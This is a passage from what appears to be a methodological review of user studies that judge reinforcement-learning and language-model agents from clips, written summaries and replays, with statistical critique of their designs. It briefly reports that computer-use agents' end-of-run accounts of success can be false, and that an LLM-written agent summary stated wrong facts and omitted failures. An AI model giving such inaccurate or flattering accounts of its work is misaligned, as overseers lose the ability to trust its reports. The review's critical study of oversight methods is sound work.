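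The paper also doesn't say whether the demonstrations showed each version's points. If they did, the high-contrast group could have compared two numbers that the program had chosen to be as far apart as possible. Even if the points were hidden, a viewer who knows the rules could add them up herself, as with Pacman, and if she saw the whole game instead of a short clip, she could work out the full score. She would still have to guess how the versions compare on the other boards.

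### Letting the agent play for a bonus

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game. Their bonus, up to £1, was proportional to the score. The high-contrast group let the agent play most often, but the evidence is weak. In one-sided tests, its difference from the random-board group was significant (p = 0.02), but its differences from the same-board group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078) were only marginal.

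The final agents' scores give better evidence that the high-contrast board helped. Averaged over the 18 boards, final agents scored 9.77 in the high-contrast group, 9.02 in the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 in the control group (p < 0.0001). Each participant had one final agent, so these tests do not count anyone twice. The gain over the random board is modest, equivalent to seven or eight steps. The gap with the control group is larger partly because its members could not refuse an update. According to the 2026 abstract, people who saw the same board also ended up with better agents than the random-board and control groups, so judging by a single familiar board was still useful.

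Solomon and colleagues found that, in the high-contrast group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). They found no such difference in the other groups. This difference is better evidence of appropriate trust than a high rate of delegation, because it relates people's decisions to the quality of their agents.

The high-contrast group was more willing to delegate to the agent, but the paper doesn't show that this was the right choice, because it doesn't compare the agents' scores with the participants' own. Participants rated the agent's skill against their own on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal. The average was 3.64 in the high-contrast group, 3.13 in the same-board group and 3.09 in the control group, so people generally thought they played better than the agent. If they were right, most of them would have earned more by playing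 themselves, and the high-contrast group's greater willingness to delegate would have reduced its bonuses.

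## Clips compared with written summaries

People who watch clips have to work out for themselves what the agent is doing. A written summary can describe this directly, but readers then depend on the writer having understood the agent correctly. In *SySLLM* (2025), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir had a language model write such summaries and compared them with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. They first posted the paper in March 2025, and a revised version, *From Actions to Words*, appeared at a conference in May 2026.

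### From recorded play to a written summary

The language model does not watch the game. It reads a written record of it, which the method (also called SySLLM) produces and uses as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 games.
2. At each step, a program with fixed rules describes in words what the agent can see and which action it takes, such as "move forward". It stores these descriptions with the number of the game, the number of the step and the reward so far.
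3. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, receives the whole record, a description of the task and a list of things to look for. The list includes recurring patterns, ways of handling obstacles, the number of steps and the success rate.
4. The model writes ten summaries. A second model turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method averages the ten lists. It keeps the summary that is fifth closest to the average.

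Admoni and colleagues chose the fifth because the closest summaries tend to be too general and the most distant ones too specific. This avoids choosing an unusual summary, but if most of the ten share a mistake, the chosen one will probably have it too.

Some records are too long for the model to read at once. In the revised version, the method splits these records into parts, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. Either stage could omit a rare failure, because the method looks mainly for recurring behaviour.

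### The agents and the two tasks

The user study used Unlock, a task from a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. The agent has to pick up a key and open a door within 70 steps. The three agents performed very differently over 500 games:

| Agent | What it sees or does | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | sees 11 by 11 squares | 93% | 20 |
| Short-sighted | sees 3 by 3 squares | 77% | 44 |
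| Random | picks every action at random | 0% | 70 |

The revised version gives the goal-directed agent a view of 7 by 7 squares but reports the same number of participants and the same preference result, so it is unclear which agent people saw.

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific and kept 192. In the preference task, each participant watched two minutes of full games by the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then rated a written summary and a video summary of that agent on eight qualities, including clarity, completeness and accuracy. The written summary got higher ratings on all eight, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

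The paper also reports an average preference for the text of 5.97 out of 7. This number probably measures how strongly people preferred whichever format they chose, because the average could hardly have been so high if a quarter of them had answered on the video side of a single scale.

Some participants liked the written summaries because they didn't have to interpret the video themselves. One called the written information "objective" and her own reading of the video "subjective". Another thought the summary explained why the agent turned at odd moments. But the language model that wrote the summaries had only a record of observations, actions and rewards, so the reasons it gave were also guesses.

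In the matching task, each person saw summaries in only one format. For each of the three agents, she read or watched a summary and picked the agent it described from three videos of about 20 seconds. Anyone who got all three right earned a £1 bonus. Both groups did better than guessing, and the differences between them were not significant:

| Agent to identify | Odds ratio, text against video | p | Confidence |
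|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.58 | 0.31 | no significant difference |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 | no significant difference |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 | higher with text (p = 0.0008) |

The paper doesn't specify the direction of the odds ratios, but they presumably compare text with video. If so, the text group did slightly worse on two of the three agents.

According to the abstract, the written summaries match or surpass the videos on this task, but the data are too limited to support that claim. If 85% of the video group recognised the goal-directed agent, for example, an odds ratio of 0.58 would mean that 77% of the text group did. With roughly 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of that size.

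The videos may also have been weaker than those HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can produce. The two trained agents learned through PPO, which does not estimate a Q-value for each action, and the random agent learned nothing, so it is unclear how HIGHLIGHTS-DIV ranked the moments. Unlock also has no ghosts or lava, so a wrong turn usually adds only a few steps, and there are few moments where the choice of action matters much.

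### Whether the two groups took the same test

People given a video summary can match it to another video by appearance alone. If the agent in the summary spins on the spot and drops the key, they can look for another agent that does the same, without knowing what either is trying to do. People given a written summary have to imagine how the described agent would move before they can look for it. This is closer to predicting behaviour, so equal scores would not show that the two groups understood the agent equally well.

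But the text also contains information that makes the task easier. The prompt calls for the number of steps and the success rate, and the summary of the goal-directed agent gives a length of about 15 to 25 steps for its successful games. A reader can look for the video in which the agent opens the door quickly, much as a Pacman viewer could compare visible scores. The video summaries had no such figures. Researchers could find out how much the figures helped by removing them from the text for some participants.

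Both groups could also succeed by noticing only how competent each agent was, since the three agents differed so much in speed and success. Matching the summaries would be harder if the agents opened the door equally fast but searched for the key in different ways. Lage and colleagues' test, in which people predicted actions in states the summary had not shown, would also be fairer, because both groups would have to turn what they had learned into a prediction.

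### How an error in the text would show

A clip can be unrepresentative, but the agent did do what it shows. A written summary can describe things that never happened. The paper prints one complete summary, of the goal-directed agent, and it has at least three problems:

- It refers to 70 games, although the record contained 50. The model may have confused the number of games with the limit of 70 steps.
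- It suggests that the agent has a "limited perception range" and might do better with a wider view. This agent had the widest view of the three.
- It finds no evidence that the agent gets stuck and mentions no failures. An agent that fails 7% of the time would be expected to fail three or four times in 50 games, and the chance of no failures at all is about 3%.

The wrong number of games would not affect the matching task, because it is unrelated to what the agent does in a video. The remark about limited perception could affect the task, because the remark fits the short-sighted agent better. The text group did have its lowest odds ratio on the goal-directed agent, but that could easily be chance.

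Leaving the failures out of a summary would probably not reduce the score, because a 20-second video of the goal-directed agent is likely to show a success, which the summary would still fit. But a supervisor most needs to know about the failures.

Researchers could test for such errors by asking participants how often the agent fails and comparing their answers with its record. They could also add a false sentence to some summaries and see how many readers believe it.

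Admoni and colleagues checked the model's written summaries with six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Three students per agent watched about two minutes of video and wrote their own summaries. They then judged any points in the model's summary that they had not made themselves. A full match counted as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. By this measure, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students confirmed 82% of the model's points.

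The researchers conclude that the summaries contained minimal invented content. That seems too favorable, since the summaries lost 18% of the possible credit, though some of that loss came from partial matches. The check is also weak on rare events, because a student who sees no failure in two minutes of video has no reason to object to a summary that mentions none.

### Summaries for teams of agents

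A written summary does not need a language model. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* uses a fixed procedure to turn the logs of several agents into rules about which agent does what and in what order.

Suppose one robot clears an obstacle, a second robot fights a fire, and then the two rescue a victim together. The logs show that the rescue came after both other tasks, but not whether the obstacle or the fire came first. The procedure produces the rules "obstacle before victim" and "fire before victim", but no rule about the order of the obstacle and the fire.

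The 20 participants answered six questions with these rules and six with a separate graph for each agent. One kind of question was whether one task always had to come before another. On average, participants got 4.25 right (71%) with the rules and 3.1 (52%) with the graphs (p ≤ 0.01).

The ratings barely differed. Of seven qualities, people rated the rules significantly higher only on completeness (p ≤ 0.04), and with seven comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. The researchers told participants how many questions they had answered correctly before asking for the ratings, but participants still showed no clear preference. The researchers suggest that people may have liked the graphs because they looked like familiar flowcharts.

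Nobody in this study watched clips, so it does not show whether text works better than video, but it offers one way to avoid invented content. The researchers prove that the order of tasks in a summary of any single game agrees with what each agent did in that game, though the proof does not extend to other games. In their largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 games produced different diagrams, so even an error-free summary of one game may not predict what happens in the next.

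### Judging coding agents from replays

Language-model agents that write software or operate a computer for someone also leave recordings, but few studies have asked people to judge the agents from them. The ones described here show people whole runs, long stretches of runs, or the agent's final answer with the evidence for it, and none tests a video summary.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) is the study closest to an agent selection task. Sixteen users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each supplied a recording of their work. The researchers used each recording to build a simulated user, a language model meant to make the same requests as the real user and object to the same mistakes. Each simulated user then worked with three agents from the same point in the recording, for up to three turns per agent.

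Participants first predicted how the three named agents would rank. They then read the replays side by side without the agents' names and ranked them again. Hiding the names keeps people from simply choosing the model with the best reputation, just as hiding the score in a game keeps them from relying on the score.

Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Of the seven Claude Code users, six had expected Opus 5.5, the most powerful Claude model in the set, to do best, but only three ranked it first afterwards. Twelve of the 16 said they had learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their work.

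These numbers are almost exactly what we would expect if the second ranking had nothing to do with the first. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so by chance about 13 of 16 people would change their ranking and about 11 would change their first choice. The predictions could have been worthless and the later rankings excellent, or the reverse, and the numbers would look the same. The researchers could have checked whether participants' judgements were at least consistent by also having them rank replays from another part of their recording.

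Participants also used a different criterion for each ranking. In the first, they ranked the agents by how well they expected each to handle the work, and in the second, by which they would rather have had. Someone could expect one agent to write the best code and still prefer another that listens to her.

The material people read also differed from the agents' normal work. The agents had no network access and only the files that appeared in the recording. Participants thought that 49% of the simulated user's messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not at all. They could open the full version of each agent's turn, but they first saw a short summary by a language model, so an error in a summary could have changed a ranking.

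Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of which agent was best for each participant. In a separate part of the paper, they score replays automatically:

score = percentage of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1).

If an agent meets 60% of the goals after two messages and the real user needed five, it scores 60 × (5 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 120. Scoring the participants' replays this way would give a rough check on their rankings. But a language model writes the goals and judges whether the agent met them, and the recording may end where the user gave up before getting what she wanted.

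### What can replace the game score

Other studies ask narrower questions, which makes it easier to establish a right answer:

| Study | What participants judge | Basis for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-WhatIf* | which of three agents they would rather have had | none |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) | whether a finished run was correct | runs that the researchers had classed as correct or incorrect |
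| *HANSEL* (2026) | whether to accept or correct a web agent's answer | the correct answer to the task |
| *AgentGUI* (2026) | facts about what an agent did | the recording |

Factual questions are the easiest to mark. In the study of *AgentGUI*, an interface for following long runs, eight people answered them in an average of 90 seconds, compared with 145 seconds with an ordinary dashboard (p = 0.023). This shows that they found information faster, but someone can find every fact in a recording without noticing that the agent did the wrong task.

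Whether a run succeeded is a more useful question, but the answer is sometimes unclear. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve employees of a technology company judged finished runs by a computer-use agent. The researchers realised during the study that "insufficient" was also a valid answer for several of their examples. In *COGENT* (2026), which compares agents on 43 Windows tasks, a run could be classed as successful, failed or unverifiable after independent review of the complete recording. If researchers allow only "right" or "wrong" in such cases, they will mark some sensible judgements as errors.

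Another way to get a ground truth is to decide in advance which errors will appear. *Task-State Governance* (2026) replayed recorded runs in which the same errors appeared at the same moments for every participant, whichever interface they used. This design can measure whether people notice a particular error and how quickly, but not how often the agent makes errors in ordinary use.

*AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that judge computer-use recordings, starts from the problem that experts can assess long recordings but need a lot of time to do so. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they spot-check their agents instead of reviewing everything. It also cites three user studies, apparently including the one with the twelve employees, in which an interface for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

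People who spot-check these agents already judge them from a few moments, and researchers could test whether an algorithm picks better moments. The ground truth could be the share of tasks an agent completes, measured on many tasks with reliable checks, in place of the average score. Participants would see short excerpts from two agents' runs, chosen by an algorithm or at random, and pick the agent they think completes more tasks.

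The researchers would have to hide the agents' names, the results of the checks and the agents' own reports of success. Unlike a Pacman player, a language-model agent often ends its run with a written account of what it did, which may be false. In the study with the twelve employees, the researchers wrote notes on each run by hand and marked a requirement as completed whenever the agent had recorded it as completed, even if it was not. A participant who trusted those notes would have repeated the agent's mistake.

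## What the measures and statistics can support

Researchers who test summaries usually measure how often people judge the agent correctly, how confident they feel and how satisfied they are. Confidence and satisfaction ratings are easy to collect because they need no ground truth. If they rose and fell with accuracy, a developer could test a new kind of summary just by asking people whether it helped.

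### The explanation satisfaction scale

Four of the agent studies adapted their satisfaction questions from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Their scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements cover whether the explanation:

- makes clear how the system works
- is satisfying
- has enough detail
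- seems complete
- tells the user how to use the system
- is useful for the user's goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets the user judge when to trust it and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users *feel* they understand the system. They expect satisfying explanations to improve people's understanding, which should lead to appropriate trust and better decisions. The scale measures only satisfaction, so researchers have to test understanding, trust and decisions separately.

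The evidence for the scale itself is thin. At a meeting of researchers in explainable AI, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft statements was needed. Many found the statement that an explanation "contains irrelevant details" confusing, because agreeing with it counts against the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.

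An average of 42.75 is impossible on the final scale, where eight statements at 5 points each give at most 40. The volunteers probably rated all nine statements. The paper also reports p < 0.08 for the difference, but its test statistic (F) of 0.455 would correspond to a p of about 0.53. An F of 4.55 would give 0.077, so someone probably misplaced the decimal point.

The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, so the test gives some evidence that people rate a visibly poor explanation lower. It does not show whether they would also give a lower rating to a misleading video summary, which can look good.

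Researchers who study agents have also changed the scale. Huber et al. and Septon et al. both restored the confusing statement about irrelevant details and left out the statements about accuracy and about when to trust the system, which matter most to a supervisor. Solomon et al. asked four questions, including whether the explanation was overwhelming. Satisfaction scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

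Asking people to rate more qualities may add little evidence, because their ratings may mostly reflect one general impression. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios. Scenarios that scored well on one quality, such as completeness or trust, usually scored well on the others too.

### When ratings and stand-in tasks mislead

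*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with the decisions people made with an AI's help. It also tested a common stand-in for such decisions, in which people only predict the AI's answer.

Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients, and it was wrong about six. It explained half of its answers by showing four other meals it had classed as similar, and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the stand-in task, 183 people were told the fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations.

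| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Stand-in task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals in the stand-in task (p = 0.02), but more when it listed ingredients in the real one (p = 0.01). In the real task, 63% also preferred the AI that listed ingredients, yet people noticed fewer of its mistakes. When it was wrong, they were right 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

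Buçinca and colleagues think that a list of ingredients takes more effort to check. People had to make that effort to predict the answer in the stand-in task, but in the real task they could accept the AI's recommendation without checking the list.

Overall accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so people's preference was misleading specifically about the AI's mistakes. The finding about mistakes depends on only three mistakes per person for each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results, which makes a chance result less likely.

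The researchers also asked eleven people to think aloud during the real task. Eight preferred similar meals, as most people had in the stand-in task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants think harder. Many agent studies ask participants to justify each choice in writing, which could have the same effect and lead them to study the clips more carefully than an ordinary user would.

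Predicting an agent's next action, naming its goals and matching a text to a video are tasks that stand in for real decisions about an agent. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an argument that neither ratings nor tests of understanding reliably predict how well people and an AI perform together. Choosing between agents is closer to a real decision, but participants don't face the consequences of their choice.

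### Accuracy, confidence and satisfaction in the agent studies

The agent studies mostly found that better clips or displays improved accuracy without clearly improving the ratings:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Confidence | Satisfaction or preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips (Amir and Amir) | higher | no consistent difference | preferred, but significantly only for the best player |
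| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips (Huber and colleagues) | higher in both tasks | slightly higher when describing agents | higher when describing agents, no significant difference when choosing |
| Reward charts against HIGHLIGHTS clips (Septon and colleagues) | higher | no higher | no higher |
| DISAGREEMENTS against HIGHLIGHTS in Frogger (*I Don't Think So*) | higher | no significant difference | no significant difference |
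| High-contrast board against same board (Solomon and colleagues) | higher on average over all boards | not reported | no significant difference |
| Text against video (Admoni and colleagues) | no significant difference | higher for one of three agents | most preferred the text |

Satisfaction matched accuracy in one case, when Huber and colleagues asked people to describe agents. Those who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more accurate than those who watched random clips, and also more satisfied (3.63 against 3.17 out of 5, p = 0.021).

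In these studies, the ratings usually did not pick up a difference between summaries, and no study found a reversal as clear as the one with the meals. In most of the comparisons, each person saw only one kind of summary and so had nothing to compare it with. Admoni and colleagues showed everyone both formats and found a strong preference for one, but that format did not measurably improve accuracy.

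Ratings may also show no difference because the groups are small. With about 37 people per group, the Frogger study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratings of about 0.65 standard deviations, which is fairly large. It could easily have missed a smaller gain in satisfaction.

Average confidence doesn't show whether people are more confident when they are right. Suppose one group is right 70% of the time and rates its confidence at 6 when right and 4 when wrong, for an average of 5.4. Another group that reports 5.4 every time has the same average, but only the first group's ratings help anyone decide which answers to rely on.

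### Agents and clips are samples too

Even a reliable gain in accuracy may depend on the particular agents and clips in the study. Most of the agent studies used three or four agents and apparently one HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. If the algorithm had picked clips from different games, those clips might have been more or less revealing.

Amitai and Amir attribute three of their results to the particular clips people saw, such as the one that made the best Frogger player look indecisive. The clips hurt HIGHLIGHTS in two of these cases and DISAGREEMENTS in the other, so the choice of clips can bias the comparison either way.

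Psychologists have the same problem when they show people a few photographs or words meant to represent a whole category. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, point out that researchers seldom allow for this sampling in their analysis, despite many warnings. Wolsiefer and colleagues explain that the usual analysis supports conclusions about new participants only if they see exactly the same material, so a statistically significant result may disappear when someone repeats the study with different but comparable material.

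For video summaries, an invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people choose the better agent 60% of the time with random clips and 75% with HIGHLIGHTS, averaged over all the summaries that each method could produce. From one summary to the next, accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each person makes one choice. The standard error of the measured gain, or its typical distance from the true 15 points, is then:

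| People per method | One summary per method | Ten summaries per method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 14.3 points | 4.9 points |

With only one summary per method, increasing the number of participants from 100 to 1,000 barely reduces the error. Keeping 100 participants but spreading them over ten summaries per method halves it.

The usual test ignores differences between summaries. With this test, the standard error of a gain would be 6.5 points with 100 people per method and 2.1 points with 1,000. A gain generally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, so a 15-point gain would be significant in both cases. But with only one summary per method, that gain could easily come from which clips happened to be chosen.

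Huber et al. and Septon et al. used five to ten random summaries of each agent, which averages out chance differences in the baseline but not in the HIGHLIGHTS summary. Researchers could make several HIGHLIGHTS summaries by recording separate sets of games. They could also train several agents in the same way from different random starting points, because agents with identical training can still learn to behave differently.

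### A model with people, agents and clips

A *mixed-effects logistic model* can account for all these sources of variation at once. Let p be the probability that person i chooses correctly between the two agents in pair j after watching set of clips s. The model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁M + uᵢ + aⱼ + bⱼM + cₛ.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. M is 1 for the new method and 0 for the baseline. The other terms are:

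- β₀, the log-odds of a correct choice with the baseline, for a typical person, pair and set of clips
- β₁, the typical effect of the new method, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^β₁
- uᵢ, how much better or worse than usual person i is at this task
- aⱼ, how much easier or harder than usual pair j is
- bⱼ, how much more or less than usual the method helps with pair j
- cₛ, how much more or less revealing than usual these clips are.

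The β terms are *fixed effects*, single numbers that the researchers want to estimate. The others are *random effects*. The model treats each as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates how widely the draws vary. The more the method's benefit varies between pairs, the less certain the estimate of β₁ is.

If β₀ = 0.405 (60% correct) and β₁ = 0.693 (an odds ratio of 2), a typical person chooses correctly 75% of the time with the new method. Suppose a more capable person (u = 0.5) judges a difficult pair of agents (a = −0.8) for which the method is as useful as usual (b = 0). With revealing clips (c = 0.3), the terms add up to 1.098, which is again 75%. With unrevealing clips (c = −0.3), the terms for the same person, agents and method add up to 0.498, or 62%.

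The model can't make up for a study with too few sets of clips or too few agents. If there is only one set of clips for each method and pair of agents, the model cannot separate the method's benefit from the effect of the particular clips chosen. Three agents are also too few to measure how much agents differ. When researchers estimate a standard deviation from three values, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Comparing the agents in pairs does not solve this, because each agent appears in two of the three pairs.

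Judd, Westfall and Kenny's later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), covers several designs of this kind and provides planning tools that researchers can use to decide whether a study needs more participants or more summaries.

### Several choices from the same person

Most participants make several choices, and these are not fully independent, because someone who misunderstands the game will probably get several wrong. The *within-person correlation*, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if a person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong.

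Suppose each person makes five choices and every choice has variance σ². The variance of the sum contains five such variances and 20 covariances, each equal to ρσ². The variance of the person's average is therefore

(5σ² + 20ρσ²) / 25 = (σ² / 5) × (1 + 4ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, the factor in brackets is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. If 60 people make 300 choices, those choices carry as much information as 300 / 1.8, or about 167, independent ones. More choices per person help less and less:

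| Choices per person | Total from 60 people | Equivalent independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 180 | 129 |
| 5 | 300 | 167 |
| 10 | 600 | 214 |
| 24 | 1,440 | 257 |

However many choices each person made, the total could never exceed the equivalent of 60 / 0.2 = 300.

This correction applies when different people see each method. When everyone sees both methods, the correlation makes the comparison more precise, because a person's general skill affects both results and cancels out. With ρ = 0.2, the variance of the difference between methods is about 20% lower than with independent answers, if the methods help everyone equally.

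Ignoring the correlation between a person's answers can change a conclusion. Buçinca and colleagues found that people were more accurate when the AI explained its answers than when it did not (74% against 68%, p = 0.02). Judging by the test's degrees of freedom, they seem to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. With 24 answers each, even a correlation of 0.05 would multiply the variance by 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15, and p would rise to about 0.13. Their result about the AI's mistakes does not have this problem, because they compared each person's accuracy with the two kinds of explanation.

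Solomon and colleagues also treated several choices by one person as independent, but their main result is more robust. Even if the variance were 1.8 times as large, the p-value for the high-contrast group's advantage on harmful updates would still be about 0.005. This correction does not account for the small number of different agents and boards.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect an increase from 60% to 75% correct. They want an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% level, with different people in each group and one choice per person. The approximate number of people per group is

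n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square brackets contain the variances of the two groups' answers, and the denominator is the square of the gain. Detecting a gain half as large would therefore require roughly four times as many people.

With five choices per person and ρ = 0.2, each group needs about 54 people (149 × 1.8 / 5). With three choices, it needs about 70. Huber and colleagues had about 33 people per group, each making three choices between agents. Under the same assumptions, a study of that size has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 15-point gain. Studies this small that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, because the measured gain must be unusually large to reach significance.

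All of these numbers are correct only if accuracy does not vary from one summary to another. If it varies by 10 points, as in the earlier example, researchers need at least seven summaries per method, however many participants they recruit. With 20 summaries per method and one choice per person, about 220 people per method would be enough. The 10 points are a guess, and researchers would have to measure the real variation. Huber and colleagues had ten random summaries of each agent but only about three viewers per summary, too few for a good estimate.

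### Inattentive participants

Most of these studies recruited people online, and some participants barely look at the clips. If 20% of participants guess, a true gain from 60% to 75% appears as a gain from 58% to 70%, and the number of people needed per group rises from 149 to about 250. Guessing affects both methods, so it mainly hides real differences.

Researchers use various checks to find such participants:

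| Study | Why researchers removed people | Recruited | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septon and colleagues, Highway | failed attention question or finished too quickly | 164 | 127 |
| Septon and colleagues, Pacman | failed attention question or finished too quickly | 164 | 159 |
| Solomon and colleagues | failed attention check or gave no relevant corrections | 308 | 280 |
| Buçinca and colleagues, stand-in task | failed common-sense question | 200 | 183 |
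| Buçinca and colleagues, real task | failed common-sense question | 113 | 102 |
| Sequeira and Gervasio | did badly on a quiz or finished too quickly | 82 | 77 |

Septon and colleagues apparently applied the same exclusion rules to both of their studies, yet removed 23% of participants from one and 3% from the other. Either the quality of participants varied a lot between the studies or the rules affected the two tasks differently.

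The checks also differ in what they detect. Buçinca and colleagues asked what colour the sky is, which only catches people who are not reading at all. Huber and colleagues recorded whether people watched the videos, which is more relevant to a study of clips. Amir and Amir, Huber and colleagues, Septon and colleagues, Amitai and Amir, and Solomon and colleagues quizzed people on the rules. A quiz that people can retake until they pass teaches the rules but does not reliably screen out those who guess.

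Removing people after assigning them to groups can also make the groups less comparable. If one group watches videos and another looks at images, a single minimum time may exclude careful people from the group whose task takes less time. Septon and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing each person's time with the average for their own group, although they also required everyone to spend at least seven minutes. Reporting the results with and without the excluded participants would show how much the exclusion rules affect them.

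Even attentive participants may differ from the people who will use the agents. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not experts and professionals might judge updates differently. A surgeon who works with a robot knows more about the task than an online participant knows about a new game, and has much stronger reasons to study a summary.

### Many tests and plans made in advance

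A study with several groups, tasks and ratings involves many statistical tests, and each one can produce a significant result by chance. Huber and colleagues list 17 tests in their main summary of results. If those tests were independent and none of the differences were real, there would still be a 58% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

Holm's method is a standard correction for multiple tests. With k tests, researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 / k, the next smallest with 0.05 / (k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Only one of the 17 results remains significant after this correction: among people who also saw saliency maps, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at naming what mattered to the agents (p = 0.00003).

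But 17 may be the wrong number. Someone interested only in whether HIGHLIGHTS-DIV makes people more accurate could count four tests, one for each task with and without saliency maps:

| Test | p | Holm's limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, with maps | 0.00003 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Naming objects, without maps | 0.008 | 0.0167 | yes |
| Choosing agents, without maps | 0.014 | 0.025 | yes |
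| Choosing agents, with maps | 0.180 | 0.05 | no |

Three results now pass the significance threshold, but the p-values appear to be one-sided. Doubling the p-value for choosing agents without maps gives 0.028, which narrowly misses the threshold. The evidence that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helps people name what matters to an agent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps them choose an agent.

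Researchers can prevent arguments about which tests count by *preregistering* a study. Before collecting data, they publish their main comparison, the direction of the difference they expect, the number of participants and the rules for excluding participants. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers know which results they had predicted.

Solomon and colleagues published their anonymised data, so others can reanalyse the repeated choices. Their paper and Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* both list hypotheses. But neither Solomon and colleagues' paper nor the main text of *I Don't Think So* mentions preregistration or a correction for multiple tests. Readers therefore can't check whether the researchers wrote down the hypotheses and the rules for excluding participants before they saw the data.
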